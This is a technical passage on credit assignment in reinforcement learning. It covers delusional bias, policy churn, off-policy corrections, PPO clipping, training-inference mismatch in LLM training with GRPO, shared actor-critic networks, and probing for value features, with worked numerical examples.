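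### Values that no single policy can earn

A second kind of error can occur even without noise. The maximum in the target is taken as if the agent could always choose the best next action, but a network with limited capacity may be unable to prefer the best action in every state at once. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018).

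Their example has four states in a row. One action, "onward", leads from each state to the next and pays 2 at the last one. The other action, "stop", ends the run, except that in the first state it pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of jumping to the last state. Going onward everywhere would earn 2. But the predictions come from a function with only two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

| State | Prediction for "onward" | Prediction for "stop" |
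|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
| 2 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $-\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $-\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |

A greedy agent goes onward in state 2 only if $\theta_1$ is positive, and in state 3 only if it is negative, so no weights make it go onward in both. The best policy that any weights can produce chooses "stop" in state 1 and "onward" in state 4, which earns $0.3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. Weights of −2 and 0.5 produce this policy.

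Q-learning doesn't find the policy worth 0.5. When $\theta_1$ is negative, going onward from state 3 has a high predicted value, so the target for going onward from state 2 is high. Fitting that target pushes $\theta_1$ up, which lowers the prediction for state 3 that made the target high. When half of the actions are random, the weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. The agent then chooses "stop" in state 4, because 0.279 is more than 0.235, and earns only 0.3. When Lu and colleagues left out the conflicting updates, Q-learning reached the policy worth 0.5.

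This is strictly a failure to maximize reward, because other values of the same two weights would have given a better policy. Lu and colleagues also constructed a task in which training with $\gamma = 0$, which ignores all later rewards, gives a better policy than training with $\gamma = 1$, even when measured by undiscounted return. Like Nota and Thomas's policy-gradient example, this task shows that a training algorithm can do worse on a quantity when its formula refers to that quantity more directly.

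*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) traces these failures to alternating between estimating values with a limited function and acting greedily on them. Bootstrapping can contribute, but similar failures can occur when the values come from complete returns. Even a policy that converges reliably can be arbitrarily far from the best one. By contrast, the best policy that the function can express is always a stationary point of the policy gradient when it uses full returns.

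It is less clear how much delusional bias matters in large networks. Lu and colleagues point out that any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't express, but such combinations may still be rare in practice. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) added a penalty to deep Q-learning when the network's ranking of actions contradicts a choice assumed by an earlier target. They report better scores on a variety of Atari games, sometimes by a wide margin, and conclude that delusion arises in practice. This evidence is indirect, since a penalty that steadies the ranking could also help for other reasons.

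### Choices that keep changing

Greedy selection has no middle ground. If two actions have estimates of 0.70 and 0.69, the agent always takes the first, and a shift of just over 0.01 makes it always take the second. In a network, updates for other states can cause that shift. The spread of an update follows the same kind of formula as before, with gradients of predictions in place of gradients of log-probabilities:

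$$\Delta Q(s',a') \approx \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla Q(s,a)\cdot\nabla Q(s',a').$$

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action, using states sampled from the agent's stored experience. In Double DQN, one update on 32 transitions changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. In R2D2, a larger agent with memory, it was about 6%. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000 updates, but it takes about one. Over 10 million updates, an agent like DQN changes its greedy action about a million times in each state.

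Most of these changes in the greedy action don't seem to be improvements. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions late in training, when the agent's play was arguably perfect. This can happen because the choice of action makes no difference in many game states, such as which way to steer while falling, although most of the switches weren't between actions with identical effects. A single greedy choice is weak evidence about what an agent prefers, since the next update might reverse it without changing the score.

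Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes of these changes. The changes continued when they held the training data fixed, and also when they trained on complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets. They became far rarer when only a linear function on top of the network kept learning. The most likely cause is therefore the combination of noisy updates and a deep network in which every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that in agents with a separate policy network, unintended changes in the values cause unintended changes in the policy, and vice versa.

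The changes are useful because they make the agent try different actions. In many games, Double DQN learned about as well when Schaul and colleagues turned off random actions after the first 2% of training. When they also made the agent act on the target network, whose choices stay fixed between refreshes, its performance often collapsed. Choosing actions with a separate copy of the network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, preserved most of the benefit, so exploration needs only a small part of the churn that training produces.

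## Learning from actions the agent did not choose

Collecting new experience takes a lot of time and compute, so many training programs reuse old actions or learn from another agent's actions. The reward for those actions still changes the network being trained, but the computations that led to it may no longer be in that network, or may never have been there.

### Experience replay

*Experience replay* means storing each transition (a state, the action, the reward and the next state) and training on it again later. DQN learns this way. Suppose the trash robot grabbed a wrapper in March because of a hidden unit that responded to blue walls. By May, updates have changed that unit to respond only to glass bottles. The program then draws the March transition from storage and uses it to update the current network. The stored state contains no bottle, so the unit is inactive and its outgoing weights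 don't change. The update instead credits units that this state activates in the current network, such as one that detects wrappers.

Q-learning can use the March transition as it is. Its target needs only the reward and the next state from the stored data. Once the state and action are fixed, both depend only on the environment, so it doesn't matter who chose the action or why. (The mix of stored data still matters in a deep network, which fits common situations better than rare ones.)

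*Prioritized replay* draws transitions with large TD errors more often, so surprising rewards get more updates than well-predicted ones. Luck can also keep the errors large. If wrappers land in the can half the time whatever the robot does, the best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. The program then keeps replaying those drops although it has nothing left to learn from them. Li, Lee and Bareinboim instead replay the parts of a run whose actions contributed most to the outcome in their simulations.

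### The ratio of new to old probability

A policy gradient is an average over actions that the *current* policy samples, so it can't use old actions unchanged. Let $\mu$ be the policy that chose the action and $\pi$ the current one. For any quantity $f(a)$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, f(a) = \sum_a \mu(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\, f(a).$$

The program can therefore average over old actions if it multiplies each update by the *importance ratio*, $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$. If the robot took an action with probability 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.5, the weight is 5, because the current policy would take it five times as often. If the current policy instead gives it 0.001, the weight is 0.01, so even a large reward has little effect.

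Without the ratio, an update can favor an action that reward doesn't favor. Take a robot that used to grab with probability 0.1 and now grabs with probability 0.5, and suppose that every run returns 1 whatever it does. The gradient for the logit is 0.5 after a grab and −0.5 otherwise. The average push from the old data is

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.4,$$

which pulls the policy back towards its old behavior. With the weights, 5 for a grab and about 0.56 otherwise, the two terms become 0.25 and −0.25 and cancel. The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged also assumes that the current policy chose the actions. With old data and no ratio, adding a constant to every reward *does* change the average update.

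The ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to take an action, but not for the reason it would take it. If the old network grabbed because of a blue wall, and the current one is just as likely to grab but does so because of the trash, the ratio is 1 and the program treats the old grab as if the current network had chosen it.

For a whole run, the exact weight is the product of the ratios for all its actions. Ten ratios of 2 give 1,024, and ten ratios of 0.5 give about 0.001, so a few stored runs can dominate an update. Retrace and V-trace cap the ratios to prevent this. Both compute the target for a value estimate from later TD errors. Retrace multiplies each later error by the ratios of the actions leading up to it, capping each ratio at 1. If the current policy would almost never take one of those actions, the rewards after it hardly count towards earlier actions. V-trace also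 caps the weight on each TD error. With a cap of 1, the error for an action whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5 gets a weight of 1 instead of 5. The critic then learns the values of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one.

### How PPO clips the update

PPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that chose the actions. Write $\rho$ for the action's current probability divided by its probability when the policy chose it, and $A$ for its advantage. For each action, PPO tries to increase

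$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 0.8, 1.2)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and one above 1.2 with 1.2.

Consider an action that had a probability of 0.5 and got an advantage of +1:

1. At the first step, $\rho$ is 1, and the update is the ordinary policy gradient.
2. When the probability reaches 0.55, $\rho$ is 1.1. The gradient of $\rho$ is $\rho\,\nabla \log \pi$, so the multiplier is 1.1.
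3. At 0.65, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The smaller one is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the action gets no further push.
4. If updates for other actions have lowered the probability to 0.35, the terms are 0.7 and 0.8. The smaller one is not a constant, so the action still gets a push upwards.

With an advantage of −1, the terms at a probability of 0.35 are −0.7 and −0.8. The smaller term, −0.8, is now the constant, so the update stops pushing the probability down. At 0.65 the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The smaller term, −1.3, still changes with the probability, so the downward push continues.

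| Current probability | Ratio | Multiplier if the advantage is +1 | Multiplier if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 0 | −1.3 |

The formula sets no limit on the last entry in the table. If an action with a negative advantage has become five times as likely, its multiplier is −5. Clipping also can't keep the probability within the limits, because updates for other actions can move it past either one.

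The clipping limits are proportional to an action's old probability. An action at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes its gradient, but an action at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. A rare action that succeeds therefore stays rare for that batch, however large its advantage.

### Logs and demonstrations

In the extreme case, the policy being trained chose none of the actions. For example, suppose a person drives a trash robot by remote control and finds wrappers by their rustle. A second robot, which starts with random weights and has no microphone, learns from the log of images and actions. Training makes each rewarded action more probable, so the credit goes to whatever in the second network affects grabbing, perhaps units that respond to shiny surfaces or blue walls. The computations that earned the reward were in the person's brain, which the updates cannot strengthen. The reward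 determines which of the person's actions to copy, and training builds new computations that reproduce them.

This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "reward reinforces the computations that led to it", which Turner had already withdrawn as a general claim about policy gradients. When a policy learns from its own fresh actions, the update at least changes the network that chose them. With replay, the network being updated has less and less in common with the one that chose the stored actions as training goes on. If the actions come from another agent's log, the two networks may have nothing in common.

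Learning from logs also weakens the argument from unsampled rewards. Suppose the two trash robots that differ only in their reward for pressing the button learn from logs in which a third robot presses it. If each robot's log shows the reward that robot would get for the press, the two robots' networks differ after the first update. A developer who relies on an agent never having tried an action also has to check whether other agents took that action in its training data.

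The sign of the reward matters when training on a fixed log. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) points out that a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 on fixed data is the same as supervised training on the successful examples. Marek and Ryabinin trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and found that training on fixed data was stable only with these rewards and that negative rewards made it unstable. The likely reason is that a log-probability has no lower limit, and the same bad action stays in the data however unlikely the policy has become to take it. A policy that samples its own actions would soon stop taking it. Some of the probability removed from the bad action may also go to actions that nobody has tried.

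### Values for actions missing from the data

Q-learning from a fixed log has a similar problem, because its target uses the highest estimate among all the next actions, including those missing from the log. Suppose the log shows a robot turning left or right at a junction, each worth 0.5, but never reversing. The network still outputs an estimate for reversing, which might be 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the move into the junction then gets a target of 2.7, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier moves. A robot that was still acting would reverse, earn little and lower the estimate, but a fixed log has no data on reversing to correct it.

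Offline methods therefore hold down the values of actions that are missing from the data. Some let the target use only actions that the logged agent might plausibly have taken. Conservative Q-learning instead adds a penalty that lowers high estimates in general and raises those for logged actions. A low estimate can then come from the penalty rather than from low reward. For example, if the logged agent never pressed the reward button, the network may give pressing it a low value purely because of the penalty.

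### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Language-model training with GRPO is supposed to use fresh answers from the current model, but a fast program called the sampler usually writes the answers while a separate program, the trainer, computes the updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates two reasons why the two programs' probabilities differ. Even with identical weights, they do the arithmetic differently, which slightly changes the results. In *asynchronous* training, the sampler also keeps writing with old weights while the trainer updates its own. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a single answer can span several updates. Its first and last tokens then come from different versions of the model, though GRPO gives them the same advantage.

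The numerical gap is usually small. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured it at 0.0008 nats per token for a standard sampler, meaning the sampler gives its own tokens about 0.08% more probability than the trainer does, on average. Over an answer of 23,000 tokens, however, the same rate would compound to a factor of roughly 100 million, which makes exact weights for whole answers useless. Most programs weight each token separately instead. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this corrects for the choice of each token but not for how often the text before it would occur.

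Small numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer can ruin training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared a standard sampler with a slower one that matched the trainer exactly. With the standard sampler, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while with the matched one it reached 0.753. In a separate test with a smaller model and the standard sampler, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. With the matched sampler none did, which is surprising because updates for one token normally affect the probabilities of others.

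Marek and Ryabinin trace the damage to what they call *drift*, the same pull towards the old policy that gave −0.4 in the grabbing example. After text that is likely to lead to a right answer, the average advantage is positive and the update pulls the trainer towards the sampler's probabilities, whether or not the next token matters. After a mistake, the update pushes the trainer away from them. GRPO's group average doesn't prevent this, because GRPO uses one average for the whole question rather than one for each position in the text. The sampler then receives the trainer's weights, so the errors can compound.

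Their remedy, *score centering*, subtracts the average gradient that the sampler's own probabilities would produce at each position. Li and colleagues compared it with capped importance ratios in 40-step runs on Countdown. They used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, which solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training with a standard sampler:

| Correction | Accuracy with a low-precision (8-bit) sampler | Accuracy with a sampler that kept its initial weights |
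|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The numerical error stays about the same size throughout training, so removing the drift is enough. Old weights are a harder problem, because each update widens the gap and any remaining error feeds into the next update.

These are deliberately harsh conditions. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a mildly rounded sampler, it learned stably without any correction. They suggest that drift accumulates, so a mild mismatch just takes longer to do harm. That would explain why some teams report collapses and others don't, but they couldn't afford runs long enough to test this.

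The corrections also change which tokens get credit. Yu and colleagues show that the same gap in log-odds between the sampler and the trainer affects the ratio much more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. If the sampler's log-odds for a token are 1 lower than the trainer's, the ratio is about 2.55 when the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.02 when it gives 0.99. A cap of 2 reduces only the first ratio. Fixed caps therefore reduce credit mainly for tokens where the model was unsure how to continue, which may be where credit matters most. Yu and colleagues instead propose a cap that tightens as the model's confidence rises, which gave the best average scores on all three models they tested.

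A simpler remedy is to reduce the rounding error. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced bfloat16 with FP16, a format of the same size that is eight times as precise but covers a smaller range of numbers. They report that this nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable. However, changing the format can't correct the mismatch that arises when actions were sampled using older weights.

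The sampler can safely use older weights when the trainer's weights change more slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models, refreshing the sampler every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the highest learning rate that worked. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, ranging from 32 updates at the highest rate to 320 at the lowest. Some of these runs improved for hundreds of updates first, so a rising reward doesn't show that a run is stable.

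Old answers also affect the training of larger models. In *GAC* (2026), a Qwen model with 8 billion weights averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks when it trained on fresh answers. When the answers were 16 updates old, the model scored four to five points lower with existing correction methods, but reached 53.7% with a method that adjusts the direction of successive gradients. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead narrows PPO's clipping range for the oldest tokens, so that they can move the policy less than fresh ones.

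## Policies that share a network with a critic

An actor and a critic can be separate networks, but engineers often build them as one. A shared *trunk* turns the observation into a list of numbers, called features, which two small *heads* take as input. The policy head outputs action probabilities, and the value head predicts the return. Sharing saves computation, but training the value head also changes the features the policy uses to choose actions.

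### One loss with two gradients

The training program minimizes a single loss, which is the policy's loss plus a constant $c$ times the value head's squared error. (PPO usually adds an exploration bonus.) Take the simplest critic, which learns from full returns, with $G - V$ as the policy's multiplier and half the squared error as the value loss. A trunk weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ then changes by

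$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\,(G - V)\,x_i \left[\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial z_j} + c\,\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial z_j} \right],$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's total input, as before. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary policy gradient. The second measures the unit's influence on the predicted return, and it's the same whichever action the robot took.

Suppose the trash robot can see a light that shows its battery is full. With a full battery it will collect more trash before the run ends, so the light predicts return. But grabbing a wrapper is the right choice whether the light is on or off. One trunk unit passes on the light signal with a weight of 0.2. The value head gives this unit a weight of 0.5, and the policy head gives it a weight of 0. The robot grabs a wrapper while the light is on, the predicted return is 2, and the actual return is 3. With $\alpha =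 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the policy term is 0 and the value term is 0.25, so the unit's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.225 even though the unit has no effect on what the robot does.

The policy head may then start to use the feature. If the robot had a 50% chance of grabbing, the same update raises the policy head's weight on this unit from 0 to $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. The light now makes grabbing slightly more likely because, as with the blue wall, the policy gradient gave it correlational credit. It did so through a feature that the value loss built.

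The two terms can also conflict. If raising a unit's output would make the chosen action less likely but raise the predicted return, the terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, the features may suit prediction but not the policy if the value loss dominates, and the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training if the policy's loss dominates.

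### Two levels that look alike

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a real case like the battery light. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. In one game, Ninja, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two of the levels begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the correct move in both is to go right. But a standard PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, their starting positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

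When two levels have different values but visibly differ only in their background, black in one and blue in the other, the network has to use the background to predict those values. The value loss therefore favors features that distinguish backgrounds. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels had apparently memorized how many steps remained, because its predicted value rose almost linearly through a level. An agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern.

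In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found that PPO needed shared features to do well on Procgen, so separating the networks has a drawback. The policy gradient alone may be too noisy to build good features from images. *DNA* (2022), a paper on PPO with two networks, found the policy gradient much noisier than value learning. To illustrate the danger of sharing, it trains a toy network to fit a sine and a cosine at once, with different amounts of noise in the two targets.

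Cobbe and colleagues' method, *phasic policy gradient* (PPG), uses separate policy and value networks but periodically trains the policy network on value targets too. After every 32 rounds of policy training, PPG adds a value loss to the policy network through an extra head used only for this purpose, while a penalty keeps the network's action probabilities close to what they were. PPG needed less experience than PPO in nearly every game, and the shared features seemed to help more than the better-trained critic. Running these phases too often worsened performance, probably because they interfered with the policy.

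PPG therefore deliberately adds return-predicting features while limiting changes to the policy's behavior. The policy can then use those features in the next round of training. This is good evidence that learning to predict return can produce features that help a policy learn, but those features may help because they detect objects, not because they predict return.

Raileanu and Fergus instead trained the policy network to predict the *advantage* of each action, which depends much less on how many steps remain. They called this method DAAC. A second version, IDAAC, also discouraged features that reveal which of two observations came first in a level. After training on 200 levels of each game, the average scores were as follows, with PPO set to 100 in each column:

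| Method | Extra target for the policy's features | Training levels | All levels, including new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value, at every update | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Value, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | Advantage | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, while the methods without a value loss in the policy network did best on the full range of levels. In a test on four games, a version of DAAC that predicted value instead of advantage generalized worse, even though it also had a separate critic. So the benefit doesn't come only from removing interference or from having a more accurate critic.

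Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents with larger value errors generalized better. This is weaker evidence, because they varied the errors by changing the number of training levels. More levels make returns harder to memorize and would probably improve generalization even if the policy and critic had separate networks.

### What separate networks learn

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single set of features usually can't be ideal for both the actor and the critic. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The best action depends on whether the current part is defective, while the value depends on how many parts are left. A representation that keeps only what the critic needs therefore lacks information the actor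 needs to choose correctly.

They then measured what the features of trained PPO agents revealed about several quantities. Compared with a shared trunk, separate networks contained the following amounts of information in Procgen:

| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return from here | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
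| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The critic specialized in recognizing levels and how situations follow one another, while the actor specialized in information about actions. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights. This conflicts with Cobbe and colleagues' result that PPO needs sharing. The two groups used different training setups, and Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate optimizers, which may explain part of the difference.

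The 37% is the most surprising figure because the separate actor had no value loss, yet its features contained more information about return than those of a trunk trained to predict it. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data the agent collected. The critic's predictions affect the actor's updates, and those updates led the agent to situations where the screen itself revealed more about the return. The actor's features extracted about the same share of that information as before.

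### Presence, access and use

The claim that a policy network "contains a value function" may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that some of the network's features predict return, that those features are available to the policy head, or that the policy's choices depend on them.

Researchers usually test for *presence* with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict return from the frozen network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about return, but not that the network computes a prediction of it, because the probe may be computing the prediction. The 37% is also a reason to compare a probe on the features with one on the raw observations.

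*Access* depends on the weights between the feature and the actions. In the first version of the battery example, the policy head's weight on the feature was 0, so a probe would find the feature but the policy couldn't use it. A nonzero weight isn't always enough. If the head adds 0.4 times the feature to every action's score, the softmax cancels it and the probabilities don't change. For features deeper in the trunk, researchers have to trace every path to the output, usually with gradients.

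Researchers test whether the policy *uses* a feature by changing the feature and watching the actions. They can set it to zero (*ablation*) or push it up or down (*steering*). They need to compare the result with equally large changes elsewhere, since damaging almost any important part of a network changes its behavior. A probe can't replace this experiment, because it finds the battery feature equally well whether the policy head's weight on it is 0 or 5.

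A wrapper detector predicts return, and ablating it would stop the robot from grabbing wrappers, but this wouldn't show that the robot grabs them *because* they predict return. To test that, we would need cases where a wrapper doesn't predict high return, such as when the battery is nearly empty and little further reward is likely.

The state value $V(s)$ is one number for the current situation, so it can't rank the available actions. To choose actions by value, the network would also need to predict where each action leads, or estimate a separate value for each action as a Q-network does. A policy could still use $V(s)$ as a cue, for example by moving more carefully when the predicted value is low.

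### A blind spot for buzzsaws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent that PPO had trained on the coin-collecting game CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. Its policy and value function shared every layer before the final one, which had nine outputs for the actions and one for the value. The only reward was for reaching the coin, so the value was roughly the predicted probability of finishing the level.

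*Understanding RL Vision* uses *attribution*, which divides an output among the activations that produced it, to find what influenced a network's predicted value. One middle layer had features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Coins usually raised the prediction, and obstacles usually lowered it. Once, a yellow-brown shape in the background looked enough like a coin to raise the prediction from 95% to 98%. Another time, the network mistook the agent itself for a buzzsaw, and the prediction fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error affected the agent's behavior, but each lasted only one frame, so they are weak evidence about whether the policy uses the value.

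Hilton and colleagues then edited the weights so that later layers could no longer read the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, the agent's failure rate from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failure rate from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. The network had other ways to detect buzzsaws, since making them invisible to the original agent raised its failure rate to 32.20%.

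This shows that the policy uses features that also influence the value prediction, but not that it uses the prediction itself. The edit affected both heads, and an agent that can't see a buzzsaw will run into it whether or not it estimates its return. In this design, deleting the value output would leave all nine action scores unchanged.

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value estimates in a policy network that didn't share weights with its critic. They trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other. A probe trained on the critic's outputs found value-like information in the policy network, but a method that didn't use those outputs mostly found which side the ball was on and which way it was moving. The ball's position may therefore explain most of what the first probe found. They describe the work as an early exploration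 and give no numerical measure of the probes' accuracy, so it's at most weak evidence that the policy network contains value estimates.

### Value neurons in language models

Ordinary language models have no value head, but their activations can predict whether they will answer correctly. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer would receive a final reward of 1 or 0. They removed the probe's least important inputs and found that it was about as accurate with fewer than 1% of the model's *neurons* (here, single coordinates of its hidden state), which they call "value neurons". The probe's predictions were moderately good before the model began its answer and much better by the end.

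To test whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, with an accuracy of 75.2% on MATH-500. Averaged over four early layers, the results were:

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
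| Neurons that a probe used to predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

This shows more than that the neurons carry value information, because the model clearly depends on something in them. But they may carry other information too, and zeroing them removes all of it. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that the value neurons overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Removing such coordinates could disrupt a model even if they predict reward only incidentally.

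Xu and colleagues also tested the model on factual questions. With the value neurons in one layer set to zero, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics, but rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one factual test and fell only from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. They suggest that the neurons are specific to reward. Answer length could explain some of this difference. If zeroing the neurons ruined one token in 500, and any ruined token spoiled the answer, about 63% of 500-token solutions would fail but only 2% of ten-token answers. A more direct test would be to raise or lower the predicted value and check whether the model changes its approach, for instance by giving up on a line of reasoning it would otherwise continue.

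The same study found "dopamine neurons", which predict how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. Zeroing value neurons in earlier layers made the dopamine neurons much worse at predicting these changes. The dopamine neurons therefore depend on the value neurons, but this doesn't establish that either set guides what the model writes. Li and colleagues' integrated policy gradient method instead looks for components that *affect* whether an answer is correct, which need not be the same components that predict correctness.

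Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect value information in a capable policy. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the best policy satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls the amount of randomness. They present this as motivation and not as proof, and it's fairly weak motivation. If we add 5 to every action value in a state, $V^*$ also rises by 5 and the policy stays the same. The policy therefore has to reflect the *differences* between actions, but it can be optimal without containing any information about how good the state is overall.

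### Does the policy get the reward through the critic?

*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, the essay in which Ringer compares training with dog breeding, argues that a model never receives its reward. One commenter objected that actors and critics commonly share weights. The critic learns from reward, and the critic's gradients change the shared trunk, so the commenter argued that the actor gets all the information about reward it needs for most practical purposes.

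Developers can delete the value head after training or ignore its output, but the features that the value loss built in the trunk remain. In the battery example, the light would still make grabbing slightly more likely. The commenter is right that sharing a network gives reward a second way to shape the policy's features, which Ringer's account of the basic method leaves out.

But "all the information it needs" is an overstatement. A shared trunk is likely to contain features that predict return, because the loss directly trains it to do so, and the policy head can easily access them because it reads the same features. Whether the policy uses them still depends on what its head learns, and training puts little pressure on the head to rely on features that don't help it choose between actions. If the reward changes after the weights are frozen, the features will also keep predicting the old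 return, as the Q-learner's estimates did.

REINFORCE and GRPO train no value head, so their updates don't include the second term in the formula at the start of this section. Return-predicting features can still arise, because many things that help a policy act, such as a wrapper detector, also predict return. Pretraining may also contribute, since a model that has read many correct and incorrect solutions may learn to tell them apart before it receives any reward. Xu and colleagues found value neurons in general-purpose Llama and Phi models as well as in the Qwen models trained to reason, so a value head doesn't seem to be necessary for value neurons to form.

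## Policies trained by gradients through a critic or reward model

REINFORCE and PPO turn rewards and predictions into a multiplier for actions the policy has taken. Another family of methods uses the critic's *slope*, which measures how the predicted return would change if the action changed slightly. These methods adjust the policy so that its action moves in the direction that raises the prediction. The critic must take the action as an input, and the action must usually vary continuously, like the speed of a motor.

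### A throw at half speed

Suppose the trash robot throws wrappers at the can, and its action $a$ is the speed of the throw in meters per second. The policy currently outputs 0.5. For this situation, the critic predicts a return of

$$Q(a) = -(a-2)^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $-2(a-2)$, which is 3 at a speed of 0.5. If each step changes the policy's output by 0.1 times the slope, the first step raises it to 0.8. The slope there is 2.4, so the next step raises it to 1.04, and after ten steps it is 1.84. The robot doesn't have to throw anything during these steps, and it may never have thrown faster than 1.

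With REINFORCE, the robot would have to vary its throws to find out which way to go. Suppose the policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the critic happens to be right about speeds in this range. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a - 0.5)/0.1^2$, so two typical throws push the mean as follows:

| Speed drawn | Return | Push with no baseline | Push with a baseline of −2.26 |
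|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2.56 | +25.6 | +3 |
| 0.6 | −1.96 | −19.6 | +3 |
| Average | −2.26 | +3 | +3 |

Both methods give 3 on average, but REINFORCE does so by comparing the results of different throws. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the two pushes without a baseline become about +228 and −222, which still average 3 but are much noisier. The slope method avoids this noise, even with a policy that always outputs the same speed. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) reports that Silver and colleagues proved in 2014 that the gradient for such a policy is the limit of the ordinary policy gradient as the randomness goes to zero.

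The two methods also have different requirements, which *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (2017) compares. REINFORCE needs a differentiable probability but not a differentiable reward, so it also works when the actions are words or the reward is a pass-or-fail test. The slope method needs an unbroken differentiable path from the weights through the action to the predicted return. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the result the *pathwise policy gradient* and notes that it is biased in practice, because the program has to use a learned value function instead of the true one.

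### Which weights get the credit

Write $f_\theta(s)$ for the action that the policy outputs in state $s$. The chain rule gives the update

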